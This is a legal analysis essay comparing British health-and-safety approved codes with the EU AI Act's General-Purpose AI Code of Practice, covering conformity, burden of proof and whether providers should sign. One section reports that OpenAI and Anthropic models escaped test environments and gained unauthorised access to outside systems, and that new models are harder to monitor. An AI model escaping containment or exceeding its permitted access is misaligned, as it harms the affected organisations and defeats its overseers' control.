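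A provider that opts out of a chapter of the EU Code cannot rely on the Code to show that it complies with the duties in that chapter, but it can still do so for the duties in the other chapters.

Under the EU Code's sixth safety commitment, a signatory need not apply the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Article 55 has no such exemption and requires "adequate" cybersecurity for every systemic-risk model. A signatory that used the exemption would therefore have to argue that the protection it did provide, perhaps very little, was adequate in the circumstances. That argument is reasonable, but following the EU Code does not guarantee that it will succeed.

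### The adequacy assessment of August 2025

The Commission published its opinion on the EU Code on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect. *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, a summary by the digital policy project CADE, reports that the Commission found the Code to meet the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* adds that the Commission found the Code contributes to the proper application of the Act. The AI Board was to issue a separate assessment. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* dates the Commission's and the Board's endorsements to 1 August.

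The assessment is of the EU Code, not of the companies that sign it. If the Code covers the duties, a provider that carries it out well should normally meet them, but somebody still has to check whether a particular provider has done so. This is a substantial question because signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could both follow the fourth commitment while accepting very different levels of risk.

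The assessment also does not bind a court, because an opinion has no binding force under the EU treaties. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court could therefore decide that Article 55 requires more than the EU Code does, though it has not yet been asked to rule on this.

The Commission can also change its mind about whether the EU Code is adequate. The current text of *Article 56* requires it to monitor and evaluate whether codes achieve their objectives, and Digital Policy Alert reports that the 2025 opinion left room for the Code to be adapted later. Until it changes its mind, the Commission would find it awkward to argue in a particular case that the Code had always been inadequate.

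There was also some doubt whether the assessment was enough to make the EU Code an "approved" code, the term Articles 53(4) and 55(2) use. The original Article 56(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, separated the adequacy assessment from the Commission's power to give a code "general validity", which required an implementing act (a formal legal measure).

The Commission used only the adequacy procedure. It would have needed an implementing act to give the EU Code general validity, although Latham & Watkins describe the endorsement as having done so. If "approved" had meant approved by an implementing act, no signatory would have been adhering to an approved code, and all would have had to show alternative adequate means.

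The European Commission avoids this result in its guidelines by treating an adequacy assessment as sufficient. This reading has been stronger since July 2026, when the EU removed the power to give formal approval but left the word "approved" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2). On any other reading, the word would refer to a procedure that no longer exists.

### Whether signatories get a presumption of conformity

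Commentators disagree about this. LexisNexis' *EU General-Purpose AI Draft Code* (2024), an article on the first draft, says that following a code gives a "presumption of conformity". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says the same about the final version. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in a version updated since the EU Code came out, refers to "presumptive compliance". The law firm RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* (2025) goes further, saying that providers who sign and comply "will be deemed to comply" with the Act.

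By contrast, Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) advises that the EU Code offers more legal certainty but no presumption of conformity, and *Boiling the Frog* interprets Article 55(2) the same way.

The text of the Act supports the second view. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) mention both codes and harmonised standards but grant the presumption only for standards. Article 40, the general provision on harmonised standards, extends the presumption to general-purpose models that meet such a standard. Article 41 does the same for common specifications, rules the Commission can adopt if there are no suitable standards. Article 56, on codes of practice, has no such provision.

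The amendments of July 2026 make the omission look less like an oversight. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), certain high-risk AI systems that satisfy the EU's Cyber Resilience Act "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, and some AI systems in machinery "shall be presumed to be in conformity" if they meet the relevant standards or specifications. The legislators evidently knew how to create both effects, but they gave neither to codes, even though the same regulation rewrote Article 56(6), on the assessment of codes.

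The Commission and the drafters of the EU Code took the same view. Paragraph 100 of the Commission's guidelines describes a code as a temporary tool for demonstrating compliance and contrasts it with a harmonised standard, which does grant a presumption. The EU Code's objectives, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". According to *Watermarking* (2026), adherence to the separate EU code on marking AI-generated content is also not conclusive evidence and does not create a presumption like the one in Article 40.

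The "conclusive evidence" clause does not by itself rule out a presumption of conformity, which is not conclusive either because the other side can rebut it. The clause does rule out RPC's version if "deemed" means that nobody may prove the contrary.

The best argument for a presumption is that Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require only providers that use neither a code nor a standard to demonstrate alternative means of compliance. This could imply that adhering to a code is enough, just as complying with a standard is. The provisions do help signatories, who can explain their compliance by reference to a text that the Commission has already assessed and need not justify a different method. But they do not require the Commission to assume that the method worked. A court could still be more generous to signatories, although the difference in wording between codes and standards makes this unlikely.

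### Who has to prove a breach

The AI Act has no equivalent of section 40 of the 1974 Act, and no article on who bears the burden of proof in a case against a model provider. The answer depends on the AI Act's procedure and on general EU law.

A case would probably develop as follows:

1. The AI Office monitors the provider, including its adherence to any code it has signed.
2. The Commission asks the provider for documents and information. If these are insufficient to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model itself.
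3. The Commission can ask the provider to take measures, which may include restricting the model or recalling it from the market.
4. If the Commission is considering a fine, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it an opportunity to reply.
5. To impose the fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.
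6. The provider can challenge the fine before the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

Because the Commission has to make a finding of infringement, it probably also has to prove one. That is the rule in EU competition law, where the Commission has similar powers to fine companies. In *Hüls v Commission* (1999), the Court of Justice applied the presumption of innocence to competition proceedings that can lead to fines, and in such cases the company gets the benefit of the doubt. The courts are likely to treat fines under the AI Act the same way, but they have not yet ruled on this.

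The July 2026 amendments also weakly suggest that the legislators expected the AI Office to have to prove an infringement. They give the Office detailed powers over certain AI *systems*, such as a chatbot whose developer also made the underlying model. The new rules on access to the case file allow the Office to disclose and use "information necessary to prove an infringement". These rules do not govern cases about models.

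The main difficulty is the requirement that some providers "shall demonstrate" alternative adequate means, which can be read in two ways. On the narrower reading, the provider must produce an explanation and evidence, and the Commission must then prove them inadequate. In British legal terms, this resembles an evidential burden on the provider and a legal burden on the Commission. The Court of Justice allows something similar in competition cases. It held in *Aalborg Portland v Commission* (2004) that one side's evidence may call for an explanation from the other, and that the burden of proof may be discharged if none is given.

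On the wider reading, failing to demonstrate alternative means of compliance is itself a breach of Article 53 or 55. The Commission would then have to prove only that the provider's explanation was missing or inadequate, not that its model was unsafe or its testing poor. This would come close to a British reverse burden. The narrower reading fits better with the presumption of innocence, but the word "shall" gives the wider one some support, and the question remains open. A provider that adheres to the EU Code largely avoids this question, because the requirement to demonstrate alternative means is aimed at providers that do not adhere.

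Suppose a signatory tests its model for the ability to help with cyberattacks, judges the risk acceptable under its own criteria and releases the model. The AI Office then evaluates the model and finds that users can easily get round the safeguards. The signatory presents its test results and its report on the model, which show that it took the steps in the EU Code.

To fine this company, the Commission would probably have to prove that the testing fell below the state of the art, or that the safeguards did not adequately mitigate the risk. The AI Office's results would be good evidence on the safeguards. They would be weaker evidence of negligence if the AI Office used methods that nobody knew about when the company did its tests. If the company had signed nothing and given no account of its testing, the same results might be enough for the Commission to win.

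The Commission has a lower threshold to meet when it asks for new safeguards than when it imposes a fine. Under Article 93, it can ask for mitigation measures once an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It does not have to prove a past infringement, so a signatory could follow the EU Code perfectly and still have to change its model.

### When a signatory breaks a measure

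Failing to carry out a measure in the EU Code is not in itself a breach of the AI Act. Article 101 lists the grounds for a fine:

- infringing the Act;
- failing to answer a request for information, or answering it misleadingly;
- failing to comply with a measure that the Commission has requested;
- refusing the Commission access to the model for an evaluation.

Breaking a code is not on the list. Nor does the Act contain a presumption like the one in section 17.

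Failing to carry out a measure matters more when the measure closely follows the Act. The ninth commitment, on serious incidents, repeats the statutory requirement to report "without undue delay". A signatory that learned of a serious incident and waited six months to report it would almost certainly breach both the commitment and Article 55. The eighth commitment includes promoting a healthy risk culture, which Article 55 does not mention. The Commission could not fine a company merely for having a poor culture. It would have to show that the company had breached a legal duty, such as the duty to assess risks, and the culture might help to explain the breach.

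Many measures fall between these examples. Article 55 requires a company to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not require a document called a safety and security framework. A signatory without one has therefore not automatically broken the law, but if it has no written plan, it may find it hard to show that it has assessed and mitigated those risks.

A signatory that breaks a measure probably also loses the EU Code as proof on that point. The Commission's guidelines do not cover a company that follows nine commitments and ignores the tenth. Under them, however, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit "in that respect", and it would be logical to treat a single broken commitment the same way. The company would then have to show that it had met the underlying duty by other means, but could still rely on the EU Code for everything else.

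A signatory's documents can also count against it. Under the EU Code, a company sets out its risk criteria, explains its decisions and sends reports to the AI Office. If it releases a model that fails its own criteria, the Commission has a clear record of what the company considered unacceptable. The company can also be fined for falsely telling the Commission, in reply to a formal request, that it has carried out a measure, even if the Act did not require that measure.

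### What a signatory could hold the Commission to

EU law protects a company's legitimate expectations when the competent authority has given it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. Published policy can also create such expectations. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will set fines, and that it may breach the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations if it departs from them.

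A signatory could not plausibly claim to have been assured that following the EU Code amounts to compliance, because the "conclusive evidence" clause is a clear warning that it does not. HSE's statement that people who follow an ACOP "will be doing enough" is a much firmer promise than any the Commission has given signatories.

The Commission states in its guidelines that, for signatories, it "will focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence" to the EU Code. It also states that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines' interpretation of the Act. If it fined a signatory without checking whether the company had followed the EU Code, the company could argue that the Commission had departed from its published approach. The Commission would reply that the guidelines are not binding on providers, that they call for a case-by-case assessment and that a statement of priorities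 is not a promise of immunity. This reply would probably defeat a claim that signatories can never be fined, but it would be less convincing if the Commission had ignored the company's adherence.

A signatory would have a better case if it had used a specific permission in the EU Code, such as the security exemption for less capable models. The Commission assessed the Code as adequate with this exemption in it, so if it later fined a company for using the exemption, it would be punishing the company for relying on a text the Commission had endorsed. The argument should work better against a fine for past conduct than against a request to improve security in future. The Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw its guidelines, and companies are not normally entitled to expect a policy never to change.

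The same facts would help a signatory to deny negligence. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that companies could not escape a competition fine on the ground that a lawyer's advice or a national authority's decision had led them to think their conduct lawful. A signatory's position is stronger, because the body that assessed the EU Code is also the only one that can enforce these duties. The signatory would still have to show that it had followed the Code properly, and careless testing would not meet that standard even if it was labelled as testing under the Code.

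If the Commission imposes a fine, adherence to the code may reduce it. The Commission writes in its guidelines that it "may" treat commitments implemented in line with an adequate code as a mitigating factor. Article 101 of the Act goes further and requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in codes when it sets the amount. A signatory challenging a fine on this ground could therefore rely on the Act itself, without pleading a legitimate expectation. But the Act does not set the size of any reduction, and the Commission could also take into account that the company had broken a commitment.

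### The British and EU positions in four cases

In the table, "probably" marks points that no court has decided.

| Case | Britain, under section 17 | EU, under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Code followed | The defendant gets no presumption in its favour but can use the code as evidence. HSE's own view is that it will be doing enough on the matters covered. | The provider gets no presumption of conformity. It can rely on the EU Code to demonstrate compliance, but this is not conclusive. The Commission probably has to prove any breach. |
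| Code broken | Once the prosecution proves the failure, the court takes the related matter as proved, unless it is satisfied that the defendant complied in another way. | There is no presumption of a breach. The provider probably loses the EU Code as proof on that point, and the Commission probably still has to prove that the provider broke the Act. |
| Another method used | The defendant probably has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that its method met the duty. | The provider must demonstrate alternative adequate means for the Commission to assess. The Act does not specify a standard of proof. |
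| Nothing shown | If the prosecution has proved a failure to observe the code, the related matter stays proved. The prosecution must still prove the other elements of the offence. | The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and fine the provider for not answering. It can probably draw conclusions from an unexplained silence. Whether failing to demonstrate compliance is itself a breach is undecided. |

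## Deciding whether to sign the EU Code

Nobody signs a British approved code. Once HSE approves one, it applies to everyone who owes the duties it supports, whether or not they have read it. Section 17 would have applied to Amey in the same way even if the company had publicly rejected the L8 code years before the death at Lincoln prison.

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act bind providers whether or not they sign the EU Code, and the maximum fine is the same. Signing affects how a provider shows that it complies and how the AI Office has promised to treat it. A lawyer advising a provider has to judge whether those promises justify the commitments that come with signing.

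### What signing involves

To sign the Code, a provider completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on signing, the form should be signed by someone who can bind the company, such as a senior executive. There is no deadline, so a provider that did not sign in 2025 can still join. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

A signatory agrees only to the text as it stands. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new version. The first review should come by mid-2027. In Britain, a revised ACOP replaces the old one for everybody when it takes effect. The Commission has not said what happens to a signatory that declines an update. That company could probably not rely on the old text for long, since the Commission would by then have a newer one to compare it with.

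A company can sign later or withdraw after signing, so a mistake need not be permanent. Withdrawing is still harder than staying out, because people will ask why. A company that withdrew just after a serious incident would look as if it had something to hide, and the Commission could still examine what it did while it was a signatory.

### What the Commission offers signatories

A signatory gets a recognised way of demonstrating compliance, supervision that focuses on its adherence to the Code, and possibly a lower fine. The European Commission also writes in its guidelines that signatories will be trusted more because they are open about their measures.

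The focus on adherence is probably the most useful of these, because it lets a company predict what the AI Office will ask about. That could spare a company releasing several models a year much argument.

Greater trust is harder to value because no company could enforce it. It may matter more to customers than to the regulator. For example, a bank that wants to build a model into its own software can check in a minute whether the developer has signed, but would need weeks to assess the developer's safety work.

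Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. According to the European Commission's page on the Code, the taskforce is meant to help signatories apply the Code coherently. A company on the taskforce can learn early how officials interpret a vague measure, and may influence that interpretation.

The Commission also offered signatories some leniency at the start. If they did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would not necessarily regard them as having broken their commitments, and would assume that they were acting in good faith. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that two lawyers at the firm William Fry argued this created a two-tier system, in which signatories would have protection until August 2026 while everyone else would face legal risk at once.

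That contrast was probably overstated, because the Commission could not fine anybody during that year. In its guidelines, the Commission also offered help to any provider that needed time to adapt, not only to signatories. The lawyers' point is even weaker now that the year is over. A company that signs today can ask the Commission for patience, but it would be unwise to rely on getting it.

### What signing costs

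The most obvious drawback of signing is the work involved. A company with a systemic-risk model has to write a safety and security framework, test against it, report to the AI Office and keep records. Article 55 would require much of this in some form anyway, so signing adds only the work that the Code requires beyond the company's own way of meeting the Act. For a laboratory that already publishes a safety framework, this may be fairly small.

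A second drawback of signing is that other people can check whether the company keeps its promises. The Code and the list of signatories are public, so a journalist, a rival or a former employee can compare what a company does with what it promised. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool, which make this easier.

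Public commitments can also have legal effects outside the AI Act. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader's conduct may count as misleading if it advertises that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it. A chatbot company that used its signature in advertising might face a claim on this basis. Many of the Code's commitments are probably too open-ended to count as firm, and a claimant would also have to show that the breach was likely to affect consumers' decisions. A company can avoid most of this risk by not mentioning its signature in its marketing.

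Some providers also think the Code demands more than the Act. The Copyright chapter is the usual example, since the Act leaves the content of a copyright policy largely to the provider. The William Fry lawyers described the chapter as close to regulation. They noted that an early draft asked only for reasonable efforts to avoid sources that infringe copyright, whereas the final version requires signatories to exclude such sites. However, the drafters also dropped a proposed measure on checking the origin of data bought from third parties.

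The Safety and Security chapter is also more specific than the Act in places. The Act requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay", while the chapter's ninth commitment sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for a first report, depending on the harm. A signatory that took three weeks could still argue that the delay was not undue under the Act, but it would have broken its commitment.

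### What a provider faces if it does not sign

A provider that does not sign the Code remains free to choose its own methods. It might, for instance, release a model in stages to small groups of users and rely less on testing beforehand. It can also change its approach without checking whether the new one still fits the Code.

Under paragraph 95 of the Commission's guidelines, a company that does not sign the Code will have to report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects it to explain how those measures ensure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models throughout each model's life. The Commission's reason is that the AI Office will know less about how the company works and will need more detail, including about later changes to the model.

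The AI Office expects every provider of a systemic-risk model to report proactively, whether or not it signs the Code. A company that does not sign has to design its own report instead of using a familiar format, without knowing in advance whether officials will find it sufficient.

The threat of extra requests depends on the AI Office's capacity to make them. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit using the new powers has 36 people. A team of this size cannot thoroughly evaluate every non-signatory's models, and would probably concentrate on the largest developers and on companies that have had accidents. Large non-signatories should therefore take the threat seriously, though small ones might receive very few requests.

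### Signing only part of the Code

A provider can also sign only some chapters and still rely on the Code for those it signs. Most smaller developers have no systemic-risk model, so they need to consider only the Transparency and Copyright chapters. A developer that releases its model as open source and qualifies for the exemption from the documentation duties gets little from the Transparency chapter, so it mainly has to decide whether to sign the Copyright chapter.

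A developer without a systemic-risk model may still sign the safety chapter, and the Commission then expects it to specify which of its models the measures will cover. Signing does not help it with Article 55, which does not apply to those models. It would sign for commercial reasons, or to gain practice in case it later trains a larger model.

If a company with a systemic-risk model signs only one chapter, there is a good case for choosing the safety chapter. Article 53 is fairly concrete, so a provider can write its own documentation and copyright policy without too much doubt about what the law requires. Article 55 is much vaguer, and a provider that rejects the safety chapter has to persuade the AI Office from scratch that its testing and safeguards are adequate.

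xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did exactly that. The Commission notes beside its list of signatories that xAI will have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative adequate means. No company on the list has done the reverse, by accepting the other two chapters and rejecting safety.

### Who has signed and who has not

In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories. They included most of the large American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI from France, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Germany, and Cohere from Canada had also signed. Many of the others were small firms little known outside the industry.

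Meta, the most prominent company not to sign, announced its decision in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. At the end of that month, xAI explained why it was signing only part of the Code. It supported the work on safety but considered other parts harmful to innovation, particularly the copyright provisions.

Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis in the reporting deadlines and the copyright measures. Its complaint about uncertainty is a less persuasive reason for not signing, because without the Code a company has only the general words of Article 55 and whatever the AI Office tells it, which are even less certain. The complaint would make more sense if Meta feared that courts or officials might later treat the Code's measures as the minimum for everyone, but refusing to sign does not prevent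 that.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. This is weaker evidence of refusal than Meta's announcement, because a company may be absent without having decided to refuse. The Commission lists only signatories that agree to be named, and it warns that new ones may take time to appear. A Chinese company might hesitate to send a foreign regulator detailed reports on its security, but this is a guess. DeepSeek and Alibaba have the same duties as OpenAI for any general-purpose model they place on the EU market.

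The list of signatories shows that signing is normal among the leading Western laboratories, but not that the Code is easy to follow or that its signatories follow it. A company may sign because its competitors have, or because it expects awkward questions if it does not.

### What a fine could cost

If *T* is a company's worldwide annual turnover in euros,

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million

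| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The maximum fine is highest relative to turnover for small companies, but the Commission must keep any actual fine proportionate.

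With no fixed discount for signatories, nobody can say how much a signature would save. A rough calculation suggests that it should not decide the matter. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion thinks it has a 5% chance of a fine. It expects the fine to be €120 million, a fifth of the maximum, and hopes that its record under the Code would reduce it by 10%. The expected saving is

0.05 × 0.10 × €120 million = €600,000

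Even assuming a fine at the ceiling and a 30% reduction, the saving is only €9 million. All these inputs are invented, but it is hard to find plausible ones that would make the discount important to a company of this size. Signing matters more financially if it leads the company to do better safety work or keep better evidence of it, and so makes a fine less likely.

A fine may not be the largest loss either, since the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict or recall a model. If the same company earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU and all of that depended on one model, withdrawing the model would cost about €333 million a month in sales, which would exceed the maximum fine within two months. The Commission keeps this power over providers that sign, but a provider that already has a working relationship with the AI Office may get a chance to fix a problem before the Commission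 uses it.

### The information requests of August 2026

The Commission's promises could be tested once it had the power to enforce the Act. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were not especially simple, and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so it has some interest in making the demands sound heavy, but it also saw the change first-hand, having found the AI Office very cooperative before August.

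The best account of who received the requests comes from Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen named no companies but confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models were among them. The AI Office asked these developers about

- cybersecurity and the physical protection of their models, so that neither people nor an AI could steal them;
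- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Not every provider got these questions. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. So the reported reason for not questioning a company was that officials already knew the answers, not that it had signed. Signing makes such a dialogue more likely, because signatories submit reports and can sit on the Taskforce, but a non-signatory could have one too.

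The Commission also wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright, again choosing them for their conduct. They had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered informal questions about copyright. At least ten of them had not signed the Copyright chapter, since the Commission lists only 21 signatories. This does not prove that the Commission singled out non-signatories, because there is no public count of how many companies it could have written to. Signing would not have excused a missing summary, since the Code does not cover that duty.

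For a company deciding whether to sign, the content of the questions may matter more than the number of letters. The safety chapter covers security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, so a signatory that had done the work could answer largely from documents it already had. A non-signatory without equivalent documents would have to assemble its answer against a deadline. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then risks a fine for not replying.

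### OpenAI and Anthropic

The harder test of the Commission's promise concerns two full signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan describes how they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

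Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the AI Act's Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Office, held a special meeting on loss of control over models, as the European Commission confirms on the panel's page.

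Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, then, there was no formal case, and nobody had found that either company broke the Act or the Code.

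If proceedings open, they will follow rules that came into force on 10 August. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces these rules, which govern how the Commission gets access to a model and appoints independent experts, and how a company can see the file and reply to preliminary findings.

The first dispute would be over whether the Act applies. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Some lawyers think it does not, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

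The exemption looks weaker if the company was already selling the model, because the words "before they are placed on the market" would not fit a released product well. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. The companies have a much better argument if the model was still in development. The Commission could reply that a provider that later releases such a model must show that it assessed the risks properly, including those that testing revealed.

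The Code may work against signatories here. Its safety commitments cover risk assessment and security throughout a model's life, including development, so a signatory might escape a fine because of the research exemption and still have broken its commitments. The ninth commitment could also be relevant, since the AI Office regards serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks, as incidents that providers must report.

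These events show that signing gives no immunity, which the Commission never promised, and that voluntary cooperation may not satisfy the AI Office. They do not clearly contradict the promise of lighter supervision. Questions about risk assessment, security and changes after an incident are similar to those one would ask to check whether a signatory had kept its commitments, so the Commission could fairly describe the inquiries as monitoring adherence.

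The events do not show whether signatories get better treatment than others, because there is no good comparison. Nobody has reported a similar escape at a large non-signatory, and any regulator would have looked into incidents this serious. Political pressure was also growing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, criticised the enforcement of the Act as inadequate after the attacks. A useful test would be a routine matter, such as the release of similar models by two similar companies, only one of which had signed, but no such case is public.

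### How the answer varies between providers

Signing the applicable chapters is usually sensible for a small developer without a systemic-risk model. The Transparency chapter provides a ready-made form, and the company saves the expense of designing and defending its own compliance system. The main thing to check is whether it can exclude infringing websites from its data collection, which could require technical work.

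A large laboratory with a published safety framework has the most to gain from signing the safety chapter, because Article 55 leaves so much open and the AI Office is certain to take an interest in the laboratory whether or not it signs. The laboratory should still expect questions after an accident, but it will have an agreed list of subjects to discuss and documents it wrote beforehand.

A company has the strongest case for not signing when it cannot accept a specific measure and has worked out an alternative. For example, a company facing lawsuits over its training data might reasonably decline the Copyright chapter because claimants would cite the chapter's commitments against it. General dislike of regulation is a poor reason not to sign, since the duties and fines apply either way.

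A company should not sign a chapter that it does not expect to carry out. If it signed, it would break a public promise and still have to defend its conduct by other means, without having prepared an alternative. An honest refusal and a well-documented method of its own would leave it better off.

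## Departing from a code and defending the alternative

A company may depart from a code because, for example, its building is old, its model is unusual or a cheaper method seems to work as well. It may then have to defend the alternative. This resembles "comply or explain", a principle from British corporate governance. Since the Cadbury Committee's 1992 report, companies listed in London have had to state whether they follow a governance code and give reasons where they do not.

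Shareholders judge those reasons, and they can vote against the directors or sell their shares. Neither safety code works exactly like this. A British employer need not explain its method to anyone in advance, and may use it for twenty years before an inspector asks about it. The employer usually faces a serious test of its explanation in court, after something has gone wrong, and a poor explanation can lead to a conviction. The EU system is closer to the shareholder model, because the AI Office expects a provider outside the Code to explain itself beforehand. But unlike shareholders, the AI Office is a regulator that can ask for changes and seek a fine.

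### What a British employer has to show

The exception in section 17 covers a defendant who met the legal requirement "otherwise than by way of observance" of the code, so the defendant's method is compared with the legal requirement, not with the code. If a code recommended more than the law required, a method less protective than the code's could in principle be enough.

It is still much safer to aim for protection equal to the code's. A defendant whose method protects people less well has to persuade the court that HSE, with a minister's consent, asked for too much.

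HSE's standard statement on ACOPs allows other methods but does not prescribe a form for the evidence. A convincing defence would normally include:

- a risk assessment that explains why the code's method does not suit the site, and what the alternative has to achieve;
- evidence that the alternative gives at least as much protection, preferably from measurements in similar conditions;
- records made at the time, which show that staff used the method as planned and acted on bad results.

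### Controlling legionella without hot water

Most buildings control legionella by temperature. CIBSE's *The heat is on*, from the professional body for building services engineers, gives the usual figures: cold water below 20 °C, stored hot water at 60 °C or more, and at least 50 °C at the taps. It adds that HSE's technical guidance, HSG274, lists biocide treatment as a second option. HSE's *Hot and cold water systems* also refers to several methods that do not rely on temperature.

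Choosing one of these may not be a departure from the ACOP. When HSE revised L8 in 2013, it moved the technical detail into HSG274 and gave ACOP status to subjects such as risk assessment. A landlord who treats the water chemically can therefore follow L8, as long as the treatment is part of a proper written scheme. An employer should always check first whether its method departs from the ACOP text, because section 17 applies only to that text. An inspector will want to know why the hot water is lukewarm in either case, so the landlord would need much the same evidence.

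Suppose a care home wants to keep its hot water at 42 °C, partly to avoid scalding residents, and to control legionella by releasing copper and silver ions into the water. Legionella multiplies at 42 °C, so the home would rely entirely on the ions to control it.

There is some good evidence that they can. *Controlling Legionella pneumophila in water systems at reduced hot water temperatures* (Cloutman-Green et al.) reports complete control of the bacteria at a large British healthcare facility that used this method, based on 1,598 water samples taken between September 2011 and June 2017. The hot water averaged 42 °C, and the calculated energy saving was 33%.

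The number of samples matters. If *n* independent samples are all clean, the highest rate of contamination that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 1,598 clean samples this is about 0.2%. For ten it is about 26%, so a care home that tested ten taps and found nothing would have shown very little. Both figures are somewhat too low because samples from one building are not fully independent.

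The care home would also have to show that its own system resembles the one in the study. *Overview of the Clinical and Molecular Features of Legionella Pneumophila*, a scientific review, describes the network in the study as new and states that zinc pipes inactivate the silver. The electrodes that release the ions need constant maintenance, and somebody has to work out the right dose for each system. The home should therefore cover the pipe materials and what staff will do if the unit stops working in its risk assessment, and record ion levels as well as test results.

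A hospital trust in Brighton had legionella controls that did not work reliably. SHP reports that the trust had fitted chlorine dioxide units at five sites, but HSE inspectors found that they routinely failed to release the required dose. The trust also relied on temperature, but the hot water in one building often failed to reach 60 °C. Between October 2010 and November 2011, it did not act adequately on 114 positive legionella tests and 651 temperature readings outside the limits. An inquest found that the infection may have hastened a patient's death.

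The trust pleaded guilty in 2015 to breaching section 3(1), so no court had to consider a defence under section 17. Such a defence seems unlikely to have succeeded. The trust had chosen a recognised alternative and had plenty of records, but those records showed that neither control was working reliably.

### A haulier's rope checks

Many defendants plead guilty, as Amey and Sanctuary did, so courts have rarely ruled on the exception in section 17. Appeals against inspectors' notices are the closest comparison, although section 17 does not apply to them.

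In *Stevenson Avonbridge Ltd v HSE*, decided by the Employment Tribunal in January 2021, a family haulage firm successfully defended its own way of inspecting ropes. In January 2019, one of its drivers was pulling a cover over his trailer when the rope snapped, and he fell and broke his leg. An HSE inspector served an improvement notice because, in her opinion, the firm was not inspecting its ropes at suitable intervals, which regulations on work equipment require it to do.

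The firm relied on its drivers to check each rope before they used it. HSE's published guidance counted against the firm, because it distinguished an inspection from an operator's check before using equipment. The tribunal nevertheless cancelled the notice, because it decided that the drivers' checks did everything an inspection was meant to do. The only practical way to examine a rope was to look at it and feel it, and the drivers were competent to do that.

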